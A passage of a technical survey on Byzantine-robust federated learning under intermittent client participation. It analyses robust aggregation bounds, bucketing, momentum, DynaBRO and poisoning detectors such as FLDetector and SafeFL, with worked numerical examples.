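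&+ \frac{20LK\gamma_c\gamma_s}{s}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + 6\left(1-\frac{s-f}{n-b}\right)\zeta^2\right) \\
&+ \frac{10}{3}\gamma_c^2L^2(K-1)\left(\sigma^2+4K\zeta^2\right) \\
&+ 165\,\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+6\zeta^2\right).
\end{aligned}$$

The bound requires short steps: $\gamma_c \le \frac{1}{16LK}$ and $\gamma_c\gamma_s \le \frac{1}{36LK}$.

The term with $\Delta_0$ is what remains of the starting error, and it shrinks as training goes on. The term divided by $s$ comes from the random draws in each round, of batches by the clients and of clients by the server. When clients hold different data, each draw of clients gives a slightly different honest average. The factor $1-\frac{s-f}{n-b}$ measures this effect, and is zero when every client takes part and 0.89 when the server draws 26 of 150 clients with $b=15$ and $f=11$. The term with $K-1$ reflects client drift, which occurs only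 when clients take more than one local step, because each client's copy of the model then moves towards that client's own data and away from the other copies.

All of these terms approach zero as training gets longer, provided the operator uses smaller steps for longer runs. With the step sizes that Allouah and colleagues recommend, the slowest term falls as $1/\sqrt{sT}$, as in federated averaging without Byzantine clients. The drift term falls faster, as $T^{-2/3}$.

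The term with $\kappa$ doesn't depend on $T$ or on the step sizes, so it stays however long training lasts. For the trimmed mean, $\kappa$ is of the order of $f/s$ as long as $f/s$ is well below one half, and the lasting error is then of the order of

$$\frac{f}{s}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2\right).$$

The constants in this term are very loose, so only its form is informative. With one local step, exact gradients and every client present, the term equals $990\kappa\zeta^2$, whereas the analysis in *Fixing by Mixing* gave $4\kappa\zeta^2$ for the same case.

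### More local steps

The lasting error contains $\sigma^2/K$ because a client's update is roughly a sum of $K$ gradients whose random errors partly cancel. Taking more local steps does not reduce the error from heterogeneity, since all $K$ gradients come from the same client's data. If $\sigma^2 = 100$ and $\zeta^2 = 1$, the bracket in the lasting term falls from 106 with one local step to 16 with 10 steps and 7 with 100.

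This benefit depends on the step-size condition, under which a client that takes ten times as many steps must make each one a tenth as long. The client therefore computes all its gradients close to the same model. The effect is much like that of a larger batch, and it requires more computation from the client. Without such a condition, extra steps can do harm. According to Allouah and colleagues, the lasting error in Data and Diggavi's earlier bound grows in proportion to the number of local steps, $K$.

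Allouah and colleagues tested the prediction by varying $K$ from 5 to 35 with $\gamma_c = 1/K$. They used the same two image datasets and four attacks as in their other experiments, with 26 participants per round on FEMNIST and 29 on CIFAR-10. They report that accuracy under the stronger attacks rose with $K$.

The result agrees with the theory but does not isolate the effect on Byzantine clients. A client that takes 35 steps computes seven times as many gradients per round as one that takes 5, so accuracy would probably have risen somewhat even if every client had been honest. The step size $1/K$ also meets the theorem's condition only if $L$ is at most 1/16. On FEMNIST, 30 of the 150 clients were Byzantine. At that share, the paper's formula requires 57 participants per round, more than twice as many as took part. The number of Byzantine clients in the CIFAR-10 runs is uncertain because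 the main text gives 15 and the appendix gives 30.

### The mean averages out sampling noise, but a median does not

Suppose a model has one parameter and all clients are honest. The value 0 best fits the data of 90% of clients, and the value 10 best fits the data of the other 10%. Each client sends an update that points from the current model to its own best value. The average of the clients' best values is 1.

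Suppose 90% of clients have their optimum at 0 and the other 10% have theirs at 10. If the server draws five clients at random each round and takes the mean, the target in a single round may be 0, 2 or 4, but the targets average 1 over many rounds. With the median, the target is 10 if at least three of the five clients belong to the minority, which happens in 0.86% of rounds, and 0 otherwise. The average target is therefore about 0.09, and further training does not bring it closer to 1.

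Larger rounds make this worse. The median's average target is 1 with one participant, 0.28 with three, 0.09 with five and practically 0 with 25, because larger rounds give a more precise estimate of the whole population's median, which is 0.

Unequal availability adds a separate bias. If the minority's clients are present half as often as the others, they make up 5.3% of participants instead of 10%. The table gives the average target with five participants per round.

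| Rule | Equal availability | Minority present half as often |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Trimmed mean, $f=1$ | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Availability alone causes the fall from 1.00 to 0.53, since the mean introduces no bias of its own. The median causes the further fall from 0.53 to 0.01. The two biases need different corrections. If the server doubles the minority's updates to make up for their absence, the mean returns to about 1, but the median's average target rises only to 0.03.

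No robust rule can avoid this kind of bias entirely. Suppose four participants send 0, one sends 10, and $f = 1$. Any $(s,f,\kappa)$-robust rule has to return 0, because the 10 might come from a Byzantine client. With five participants and $f = 1$, every such rule must return 0 in at least 92% of rounds, those with at most one minority client. With $f = 2$, the figure is 99%. An operator who raises $f$ to guard against unlucky draws therefore also excludes larger groups of honest clients from the result.

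Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured accuracy on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients that all took part in every round. Some digits were much rarer than others. When each client held a similar mixture of digits, Krum, the median and the geometric median all reached about 98% accuracy. When clients held different digits, Krum fell to 90%, the geometric median to 83% and the median to 80%, while the plain average stayed at 99%. Karimireddy and colleagues attribute these losses to models that learned only the two or three most common digits. Larger batches don't help here because they reduce only the noise in each client's gradient.

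Centred clipping also kept 99% accuracy. It shortens an unusual update instead of discarding it, so a minority still has some influence in every round. The same property prevents it from meeting the strict robustness criterion with a fixed radius.

A mimicry attack makes the bias worse. In a second test, 5 of 25 clients were Byzantine and copied one honest client. With different data on each client, the plain average reached 93% accuracy, while the robust rules reached 79% (geometric median), 64% (median) and 37% (Krum).

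A very large model may avoid the conflict between clients by fitting every client's data at once, so that all honest gradients shrink to zero at the same point. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the lasting error then disappears, provided that the squared differences between honest gradients are at most $B^2\|\nabla F\|^2$, with $B^2$ below a limit inversely proportional to the Byzantine share. Their proof assumes that all clients take part. If the limit also holds for sampled rounds, with $f/s$ as the Byzantine share, it becomes about four times stricter when an operator has to tolerate 42% Byzantine participants instead of 10%.

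### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

The server can reduce the bias by mixing updates before it applies a robust rule. In bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues propose, the server divides the participants at random into groups of $q$, averages the updates in each group, and applies the rule to the $s/q$ averages. Honest averages have a variance $q$ times smaller than honest updates.

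In the one-parameter example, suppose the server draws ten clients and groups them in pairs. A pair with one minority member averages 5, so the median is at least 5 if at least three of the five pairs contain a minority member. Bucketing raises the median's average target from 0.009 to 0.25, which is a large improvement but still far from 1.

In the test with rare digits and no Byzantine clients, grouping in pairs raised accuracy from 90% to 93% for Krum, from 80% to 96% for the median and from 83% to 97% for the geometric median. Under the mimicry attack, accuracy rose from 79% to 91% for the geometric median, but Krum reached only 53%.

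Bucketing lowers the tolerance for Byzantine clients, because a single one contaminates its whole group. If $s$ participants, up to $f$ of them Byzantine, are averaged in groups of $q$, up to $f$ of the $s/q$ averages may be harmful, so a guarantee for every possible grouping requires $s > 2qf$. For pairs, $f$ must be less than a quarter of the participants. FedRo with $s = 26$ and $f = 11$ is far outside this range, since 11 of the 13 pair averages could be harmful. By the tail bound used for FedRo, if 10% of clients are Byzantine, the server needs about 120 participants per round to keep $f/s$ below one quarter for 500 rounds with a 1% risk of failure. If 20% are Byzantine, it needs about 1,500. Without bucketing, it needs 26 and 57 respectively.

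Nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with its closest neighbours instead of with a random group, avoids this cost. Allouah and colleagues prove that it turns a rule with constant $\kappa$ into one with constant

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{s-f}\,(\kappa+1)$$

and that $f < s/2$ is still sufficient. For a rule such as Krum, whose $\kappa$ stays above a fixed value however small $f/s$ is, mixing makes the error proportional to $f/s$.

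In small rounds, however, this guarantee is of no use, because the bound on $\kappa'$ is lower than $\kappa$ only if $8f < s-f$, that is, if the number of participants $s$ is more than $9f$. If 10% of clients are Byzantine, the tail bound requires a round of about 16,000 participants. At 20%, no round is large enough, because $f/s$ has to be below 1/9 but also exceed the Byzantine share of the federation.

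The one-parameter example shows the same dependence on $f$. With five participants and $f=1$, mixing raises the median's average target from 0.09 to 0.25. With $f=2$, each update is averaged only with its two nearest neighbours. If at least three updates are zero, each zero is therefore averaged only with other zeros, and the average target stays at 0.09.

Experimental results are more favourable than the bound. Allouah and colleagues trained on handwritten digits with 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine. All clients took part in every round, and the data was divided very unevenly among them. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy over five attacks. With no Byzantine clients, plain averaging reached 98%.

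| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

These figures are the highest accuracies reached during training, so they may overstate how well unstable methods perform. The test also put bucketing at a disadvantage. With 4 Byzantine clients among 17, groups can hold at most two clients, and pairing produces nine inputs of which four may be harmful, the most that any rule can tolerate. Mixing still improved the worst result for every rule. Mixing compares every pair of updates, as Krum does, so its computation grows with the square of the number of participants.

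Neither method can make up for absent clients, because both combine only the updates that arrive. If a group of clients participates half as often as the rest, its updates are included half as often.

### Small shifts repeated every round

In FedRo's lasting error, the $\zeta^2$ term comes from heterogeneity, and the $\sigma^2$ term arises because the server keeps no record of what each client sent in earlier rounds.

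Suppose a tenth of all updates in a very large federation equal 10 and the rest equal 0. All clients may be honest, with noisy gradients that equal 10 in a random tenth of cases, so the true gradient is 1. Or a tenth of the clients may be Byzantine and always send 10, while the honest ones always send 0, so the true gradient is 0. If the server draws clients at random and keeps no record of them, it receives the same data in both cases, so any estimate it makes will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

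A server that records each client's updates can soon determine whether all clients are honest or a tenth are Byzantine. Every client's average approaches 1 in the first case, while most clients average 0 and a few average 10 in the second.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Learning from History*. They call an algorithm permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when someone shuffles the clients' names separately in each round. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median all have this property when the server applies them to fresh gradients, and so does FedRo. For any such algorithm there is a strongly convex problem on which the error remains at least of the order of

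$$\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

however many rounds the server runs. Here $\beta$ is the Byzantine share and $\mu$ measures how steeply the bowl-shaped error surface curves.

ALIE exploits this weakness, because honest noise cancels over many rounds and the attackers' repeated shift does not.

### Client momentum and absent clients

Client momentum is the usual remedy. Each client keeps a running average $m_i$ of its own gradients and sends that average instead of its latest gradient $g_i$:

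$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,m_i + \alpha\, g_i .$$

The weight of a gradient falls by a factor of $1-\alpha$ each time the client takes part again. If the noise in different gradients is independent, the variance of the running average settles at

$$\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{2j} = \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,\sigma^2 .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, this variance is $\sigma^2/19$, the same as for a plain average of 19 gradients. A Byzantine shift repeated in every round does not shrink. A shift of one standard deviation of the original noise is now 4.4 standard deviations of the reduced noise away from the honest average, which makes it much easier for a robust rule to limit.

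Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum removes the lasting error caused by noise when clients have similar data and take part in every round. The average squared gradient then falls at a rate of about $\sigma\sqrt{(\beta + 1/n)/T}$ if $\alpha$ decreases in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, momentum generally improved all five robust rules they tested, especially against ALIE and inner-product manipulation.

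The benefit depends on clients coming back. A client that is present in 1% of rounds takes about 1,900 rounds to supply 19 gradients. In a 500-round training run, it takes part about five times. Longer training helps, but the theory then requires a smaller $\alpha$ and therefore more gradients per client.

Old gradients cause a further problem, because the client computed them for earlier versions of the model. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the gradients in a client's momentum are on average 9 rounds old if the client participates in every round, and 900 rounds old if it participates in 1% of rounds. Momentum then replaces random noise with a systematic error, which is small only if the model has changed little over those rounds.

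Uneven participation also leaves some clients with much noisier momentum than others. Suppose half of the honest participants have long records and the other half are new and send their first gradient unchanged. The average variance among honest participants is then $0.53\sigma^2$, compared with $0.05\sigma^2$ if all of them had long records, and the error allowed by the robustness guarantee is proportional to that average. If newcomers instead start from a momentum of zero, their first update is a tenth of their gradient, and their updates reach only 41% of full size after five participations. Rarely available clients then have too little influence even before the robust rule is applied.

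Allouah and colleagues leave momentum out of FedRo because $n$ is usually much larger than $s$ in practice, so individual clients may take part in too few rounds to reduce their noise with earlier gradients. As a result, FedRo's lasting error exceeds the best known result for full participation by a term on the order of $\kappa\sigma^2$. They describe closing this gap in the federated setting as an open problem.

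How serious the gap is depends on how often each client participates. In Allouah and colleagues' FEMNIST experiment, with 26 of 150 clients per round, each client takes part about 87 times in 500 rounds and supplies 19 updates within about 110 rounds. Momentum is feasible there, as it would be for a group of hospitals. If no client ever returns, the server cannot close the gap by using past updates. In the example with zeros and tens, it would have only one update from each client and could not use its records to tell noisy honest clients from Byzantine ones. Only the clients could reduce the noise, by using larger batches or more local steps.

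Otsuka and colleagues have since studied the intermediate cases. They argue that FedRo fails under attacks such as ALIE because it has no way to reduce noise. Their server therefore stores momenta as the updates for absent clients.

### When different clients become Byzantine

Records of past behaviour are useful only if they describe how a client behaves now. A phone may send faulty updates until a software patch fixes it, or an attacker may control it for a week. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that their lower bound for algorithms without memory applies to every algorithm if different clients can be Byzantine in each round, because a client's identity then gives no information about whether its current update can be trusted.

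In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) study how many changes in the set of Byzantine clients an algorithm can withstand. In their model, all clients take part in every round and fewer than half are Byzantine at any time. Long memory is harmful in this setting because a client that has recovered still sends a momentum that contains its earlier harmful gradients. Dorfman and colleagues construct an attack on client momentum that needs changes in only about $\sqrt{T}$ of the $T$ rounds.

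An experiment on handwritten digits demonstrated the effect with 17 clients, 8 of which were Byzantine and flipped the signs of their updates. The experimenters chose a new set of 8 at random at regular intervals. Momentum with $\alpha = 0.01$ failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, while training with $\alpha = 0.1$ still worked well when it changed every 20 rounds. These results are consistent with momentum averaging each client's updates over roughly the last $1/\alpha$ rounds. After one change, a client has a 72% chance of having been Byzantine in at least one of the last two periods. If the average covers both periods, most clients send a momentum that includes sign-flipped updates, even though honest clients are a majority in every round.

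Intermittent participation makes a client's momentum retain old gradients for more rounds. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a client present in 1% of rounds needs about 1,000 rounds to replace most of its momentum, compared with about 10 for a client present in every round. A client that recovers from a fault may keep sending harmful updates throughout that time. Shortening the memory to prevent this gives up some of the noise reduction, which was already weak for clients that rarely participate.

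The alternative that Dorfman and colleagues propose, DynaBRO, reduces noise within a round. The server draws a random number $J$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, and each client computes $2^J$ gradients of the current model. The server applies its robust rule to single gradients, which gives $a_0$, to each client's average over half of its gradients, which gives $a_{J-1}$, and to the averages over all of them, which gives $a_J$. It then moves the model along

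$$a_0 + 2^J\left(a_J - a_{J-1}\right).$$

If $2^J$ exceeds $T$, it uses $a_0$ alone. Each difference occurs with probability $2^{-J}$ and is multiplied by $2^J$, so on average the intermediate results cancel, leaving the aggregate that the server would get if every client used a batch of roughly $T$ gradients. Yet a client computes only about $\log_2 T$ gradients per round on average, or 13 when $T$ is 10,000.

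Changes in which clients are Byzantine do no harm between rounds, because nothing carries over from one round to the next. Changes during a round can do harm, because the factor $2^J$ magnifies any error in the difference. DynaBRO therefore filters out the difference when it is larger than honest noise could plausibly produce. With this filter, it converges about as fast as if the Byzantine clients had stayed the same, even when they change during about $\sqrt{T}$ of the $T$ rounds.

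In the experiment with 17 clients, the method's accuracy was stable at every rate of change, with the total number of gradients held equal. On CIFAR-10, Dorfman and colleagues let each of 25 clients turn Byzantine at random for a limited time. Momentum did slightly better when about 9% of clients were Byzantine on average, but the new method did much better when about a third were and some rounds had a Byzantine majority. They ran these experiments without the filter, so the results don't measure how well the filter works.

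A method that needs no history suits clients who rarely return, but two of its assumptions fit phones badly. The proofs assume that all clients have the same data distribution, and Dorfman and colleagues say that applying the method directly to heterogeneous data gives suboptimal bounds. The method also occasionally needs very large batches. In a run of 10,000 rounds, about 18 would require at least 1,024 gradients from every participant. A phone with a few hundred examples would have to reuse them, and its average would approach the gradient of its own small dataset instead of the gradient that all clients are assumed to share.

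## Why poisoning detection weakens when clients are seen rarely

A robust aggregation rule limits the influence of every update, whereas a poisoning detector decides which clients or updates are Byzantine, and the server excludes them or reduces their weight. If the decisions are right, honest clients with unusual data keep their full influence, which robust rules cannot guarantee. Some detectors compare the updates within a single round, which is unreliable when few clients take part. Others compare a client's update with the same client's earlier updates, which is unreliable when clients are often absent.

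### Comparing clients within one round

Many detectors cluster a round's updates and treat the largest cluster as honest. This works only if most participants are honest and send similar updates. *FedNIA* (2025), which tests how submitted models react to noise, assumes that every client takes part in every round and that fewer than half are Byzantine.

When most participants in a round are Byzantine, the detector flags the honest updates as malicious. In the earlier example, the three of five participants that send −9 form the largest cluster, so the server discards both honest updates and moves the model by −9. The detector does more harm here than the trimmed mean, which still keeps one honest value.

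Small rounds also distort outlier scores, even when most participants are honest. Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, measure how far each client's model lies from the previous global model. They remove clients whose distance is more than $\lambda$ standard deviations above the round's mean. The name of this test, the three-sigma rule, suggests $\lambda = 3$. But an extreme value also raises the mean and the standard deviation, so that among $s$ values none can lie more than

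$$\frac{s-1}{\sqrt{s}}$$

sample standard deviations above the mean. For ten participants, the default in the paper, the limit is 2.85, and a cut at three can never remove anyone. If four of the ten send equally extreme updates, they lie at most 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

Han and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 3 with 40% of clients malicious, and 0.5 worked best. The arithmetic explains why a low value was necessary, but a low value also removes many honest clients. If all participants are honest and their distances are roughly normally distributed, a cut at 0.5 removes about 31% of them. The paper's theorem bounds this false-alarm rate at 0.15% for $\lambda=3$, but only at 70% for $\lambda=0.5$. To remove fewer honest clients, the server applies the cut only after a separate check has raised an alarm.

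Scores based on the median have the opposite problem, since they can flag honest clients in small rounds. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) presents FedMAST, a backdoor detector that measures 22 properties of each update and expresses each as a distance from the round's median. The unit is 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (the median of those distances), which equals one standard deviation for normally distributed values in a large round. An extreme value hardly affects this unit, but in a small round the unit can be tiny by chance. With three honest participants, one of them lies more than three units from the median in 33% of rounds, compared with 0.27% of clients in a very large round. FedMAST reduces such false alarms by combining the properties into three scores and usually requiring two of them to agree.

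Comparing clients within a round can still work when most of them are Byzantine, provided they are measured against a reference fixed in the previous round, which the majority cannot change. Suppose six Byzantine clients send models at distance 1 from the previous global model and four honest clients send models at distance 0. The mean distance is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.52, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the cut is at 0.86 and the server removes the six Byzantine clients. But if an earlier round damaged the global model, honest clients have to send models far from it to repair it, and the server may remove them instead.

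Attackers also receive the previous global model and can adapt to it. For adaptive attackers, Han and colleagues replace the reference with one that Multi-Krum computes from the current round's updates, but a Byzantine majority in that round can then determine the reference.

### Comparing a client with its own past

A client with unusual data stands out from other clients but may be consistent over time. FLDetector, published in 2022, relies on this consistency. According to the summary in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the server predicts a client's model from earlier ones and flags the client if the model it sends differs significantly from the prediction over several rounds.

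The prediction starts from the gradient $g_i^{t-1}$ that client $i$ sent in the previous round. Since then the model has moved from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$, so the server expects

$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H_t\,(x_t - x_{t-1}),$$

where $\hat H_t$ estimates how gradients change as the model moves. The server computes one estimate for all clients from recent changes in the global model and the aggregated gradient.

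The server then measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual gradients and divides it by the sum of all clients' distances in that round. The client's suspicion score is the average of these normalised distances over several recent rounds. If the scores form more than one group, the server splits them in two with k-means clustering, which assigns each value to the nearest of $k$ centres, and flags the group with the higher average.

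Suppose a model has one parameter and each honest client's gradient is $x - c$, where $c$ is the value that best fits its data. Most clients have $c=0$ and one has $c=10$. When the model is at 2, most clients send a gradient of 2 and the unusual client sends −8. The model then moves to 1.5, and the server correctly predicts gradients of 1.5 and −8.5. The unusual client's mismatch is zero, although comparing it with other clients in the same round might have flagged it. If a Byzantine client sends 3 and then −6, the server predicts 2.5 for the second gradient, so the mismatch is 8.5.

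FLDetector depends on attackers being harder to predict than honest clients. A Byzantine client that trains normally on mislabelled data is as predictable as an honest one, so its suspicion score stays low even with full participation.

The server cannot predict a new client's gradient because it has no earlier gradient to start from. For a returning client, it has to account for all the movement of the model since that client last took part. For example, a client might send a gradient of 2 when the model is at 2, then return when the model has just moved from 0.1 to 0. If the server uses only the last round's movement, it predicts a gradient of 1.9, and the client looks suspicious when it correctly sends 0.

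Using the model's full movement helps, but it makes errors in $\hat H_t$ matter more. If the server's estimate is 1 and the client's true value is 1.2, the mismatch is 0.1 after the model has moved by 0.5 and 0.4 after it has moved by 2. An honest client's score therefore rises the longer it is absent, provided the model keeps moving in one direction.

The scores also stop being comparable between clients. The normalised distances in a round add up to 1, so their average is 0.02 in a round of 50 clients and 0.2 in a round of five. A client that takes part in small rounds therefore gets a higher score. If $\pi = 0.1$, each client appears only once on average in the last ten rounds. K-means may then compare an average of ten observations with a single observation, whose standard deviation is about three times as large. Honest clients with few observations are more likely to end up in the high-scoring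 group.

*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) proposes MUD-HoG, which keeps two records of each client. The short history is the average of the client's gradients over the last three rounds, and the server uses it to find clients that flip signs or add noise. The long history is the sum of all the gradients the client has sent, and it should reveal clients that persistently try to change how the model labels particular classes. The server splits the long histories into two groups with k-means and treats the smaller group as attackers. However, unless the groups are equal in size, k-means produces a smaller group even when there are no attackers.

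Gupta and colleagues tested the detection method with 40 clients over 40 rounds. The attackers were active in every round and made up as much as 47.5% of the clients. The server waited for three rounds of history and made a firm decision about a client only if it flagged that client in two consecutive rounds. With 27.5% of clients malicious, it detected sign-flipping and additive-noise attacks from round 4, and label-flipping attacks by round 6.

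Few of these steps would work with $\pi=0.1$. If participation is independent between rounds, only 27% of clients have taken part in any of the last three rounds, and only one in 1,000 has taken part in all three. The probability that a given client takes part in two given consecutive rounds is 1%. The long history is also a sum, so it grows with the number of appearances. A client seen 36 times has a sum about nine times as long as a similar client seen four times, and k-means may separate frequent clients from rare ones instead of honest clients from Byzantine ones. Dividing by the number of appearances corrects the length, but the rare client's average still has three times the noise.

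Detection that uses simpler records weakens too. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P, 2026) uses only the training error that each client reports. The server compares this error with the one the client reported in the previous round and reduces the client's weight if the relative change is unusually large or small. If the model's error falls by 5% per round, an honest client that returns after ten rounds reports an error 40% lower than its last one, which could look like manipulation.

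In an experiment with five clients and 20 rounds, accuracy on handwritten digits was 84% with the detector and 41% with plain averaging. The described attack targets the reported error, but plain averaging does not use that number, so it is unclear how the attack reduced accuracy. A Byzantine client could also send a harmful update with a plausible false report.

### How many appearances a verdict needs

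Suppose every appearance gives the server one score for the client. Honest scores have mean 0, Byzantine scores have mean 1, and both have standard deviation 1. The server flags a client if its average score exceeds 0.5. With $k$ independent scores, the average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{k}$, and the probability of wrongly flagging an honest client is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}}{2}\right),$$

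where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 31% after one appearance, 16% after four and 0.6% after 25.

The server needs $k/\pi$ rounds on average to collect $k$ scores from a client that participates in a fraction $\pi$ of rounds. Collecting 25 scores takes about 250 rounds if the client participates in a tenth of rounds, and about 2,500 if it participates in a hundredth. If the client's scores change as training proceeds, or if successive scores are correlated, 25 may not be enough to detect poisoning.

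A Byzantine client sends the same number of updates before the server has $k$ scores for it, whether it participates often or rarely. But if $\pi T$ is below $k$, training usually ends before the server has enough scores to classify the client reliably.

Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, make a similar argument in a theorem. If the attack shifts a client's updates by a vector $\delta$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, a test needs at least

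$$k \ge \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}}\right)^2\sigma^2}{\|\delta\|^2}$$

observations. Here $\alpha$ is the accepted false-alarm rate, the power is the desired probability of detection, and each $z$ is the corresponding point of the normal distribution. For a 5% false-alarm rate, 90% power and a shift of one standard deviation, the test needs 11 observations. For a shift half as large, it needs about four times as many.

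A client's number of appearances in $T$ rounds is binomial. In 100 rounds, the probability that a client appears fewer than 11 times is 58% if $\pi=0.1$ and 99% if $\pi=0.05$. Behfar and Mortier give a simpler lower bound, $1-\pi T/k$, which is only 9% and 55% in these cases, with $k=11$. They conclude that detectors based on client history fail with high probability under intermittent participation. That is too general, since the result depends on $\pi T$. In 300 rounds with $\pi=0.1$, a client almost always appears at least 11 times.

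When Byzantine clients are rare, most flagged clients can be honest even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 10 of 10,000 clients are Byzantine and the server has 25 scores for each client. With a threshold of 0.5, the server flags nearly all the Byzantine clients and about 62 honest ones.

### Excluding rare honest clients or admitting new Byzantine ones

The server can demand stronger evidence from clients it has seen only a few times. If 10% of clients are Byzantine, honest clients outnumber them by nine to one. An average score $m$ after $k$ appearances is $e^{k(m-1/2)}$ times as likely for a Byzantine client as for an honest one. To make as few mistakes as possible overall, the server should flag the client only if this ratio exceeds 9, which gives the threshold

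$$m > \frac12 + \frac{\ln 9}{k}.$$

The table compares this threshold with the fixed one.

| Appearances | Fixed threshold 0.5: honest flagged | Fixed: Byzantine missed | Adjusted threshold | Adjusted: honest flagged | Adjusted: Byzantine missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 2.70 | 0.35% | 96% |
| 4 | 16% | 16% | 1.05 | 1.8% | 54% |
| 9 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.74 | 1.3% | 22% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.59 | 0.16% | 2% |

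In a federation of 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, the fixed threshold flags about 28 honest clients and 7 Byzantine ones after each client has appeared once. The adjusted threshold flags almost no honest clients but misses nearly all the Byzantine ones. No threshold avoids this tradeoff, because one noisy score contains too little information.

Whether it is worse to exclude honest clients or admit malicious ones depends on the federation. Rarely available clients often hold data that others do not, so excluding them adds to the bias that their absence already causes. Admitting new clients on little evidence is dangerous where accounts are easy to open, because an attacker can switch to a new identity before the server has enough scores to flag the old one. Byzantine clients can also behave honestly until they have built up a good record.

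False alarms do much more harm when exclusion is permanent. If the server recalculates a client's average after every appearance and permanently excludes the client the first time that average exceeds 0.5, about 47% of honest clients are eventually excluded, most of them after their first few appearances. Waiting for a minimum number of appearances avoids most of these errors but admits Byzantine updates in the meantime. Dou and colleagues ignore a flagged client only for the current round. Their reasons are that a Byzantine client may attack in only some rounds and that permanent removal could exclude honest clients.

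When a phone takes part only once, the server has no history for it and must judge its update against the other participants' updates, the global model or the server's own data.

### SafeFL's test at five participation levels

Dou and colleagues tested nine detectors, including two versions of their own method, SafeFL, with different numbers of participants. SafeFL requires no history for individual clients. During the first 25 to 30 rounds, depending on the dataset, the server clusters the updates, aggregates the largest cluster and stores the resulting global models. It then creates 100 synthetic training examples and adjusts them until training a stored model on them for 15 steps produces a model close to the one stored 15 rounds later. In later rounds, the server measures each client's error on these examples. SafeFL-ML flags clients with errors above the median, while SafeFL-CL clusters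 the errors and keeps the largest cluster.

The main experiments used full participation. An appendix reports detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the server selects 20%, 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the clients in each round. These tests used 100 clients, 30% of them malicious by default. The table gives each method's average accuracy over the six attacks at three of these participation levels, and its lowest accuracy at 20%.

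| Detector | 20% selected | 50% selected | All selected | Lowest result at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 80.7% | 82.0% | 81.8% | 74% |
| FLDetector | 79.7% | 79.5% | 87.7% | 74% |
| FLTrust | 82.5% | 80.0% | 79.0% | 73% |
| DeepSight | 82.8% | 81.5% | 83.7% | 74% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 87.7% | 86.8% | 85.0% | 74% |
| FreqFed | 81.3% | 83.7% | 84.7% | 77% |
| FedREDefense | 82.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 79% |
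| SafeFL-ML | 91.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 87% |
| SafeFL-CL | 96.2% | 95.0% | 98.2% | 92% |

These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because a detector that flags no clients would score 70%. For seven of the nine detectors, the lowest result at 20% participation is within ten points of that baseline. At 50% participation, FLDetector scores 62%, below the baseline, under an attack that combines two kinds of backdoor.

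FLDetector, which depends most directly on each client's previous update, loses the most accuracy when participation falls. Two attacks account for most of this loss. As participation drops from 100% to 20%, accuracy falls from 96% to 75% against an attack designed for the trimmed mean, and from 100% to 79% against one that enlarges poisoned updates. Against the trimmed-mean attack, accuracy has already fallen to 75% at 80% participation, which suggests that the cause is missing previous rounds rather than too few observations.

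The test cannot measure how detection performs when a client appears only a few times, such as twice in a whole training run. With the default 1,500 rounds, each client appears about 300 times even at 20% participation. In the example with scores of mean 0 and 1, 25 appearances were enough to reduce the error rate to 0.6%.

Several of the figures also call for caution. SafeFL-ML flags about half of the participants by definition. With 30 malicious clients among 100, it must therefore flag at least 20 honest ones, so its accuracy with full participation cannot exceed about 80% unless many errors are exactly equal. The paper reports 89% to 95% for the six attacks. With no malicious clients, accuracy should be about 50%, but the paper reports 94%. In another table in the appendix, 44 of the 45 numbers are identical for two different attacks. The comparison between methods may still be informative,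 except where they differ by only a few points.

Rare participation makes the false exclusion of honest clients worse, but this was already a serious problem for FLDetector and FLAME when every client was present and there was no attack. Under those conditions, FLDetector's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65% and FLAME's was 57%, so they flagged 35% and 43% of honest clients. Across the five datasets, FLDetector flagged between 32% and 48%.

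*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also finds that FLDetector could not identify malicious clients accurately in many tests, and attributes this to differences in the clients' data. It proposes FLForensics, which looks for the responsible clients after an attack instead of during training, and reports that this method is nearly perfectly accurate. Identifying the clients afterwards gives the server the longest possible history but does not prevent the damage.

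### Proposed repairs

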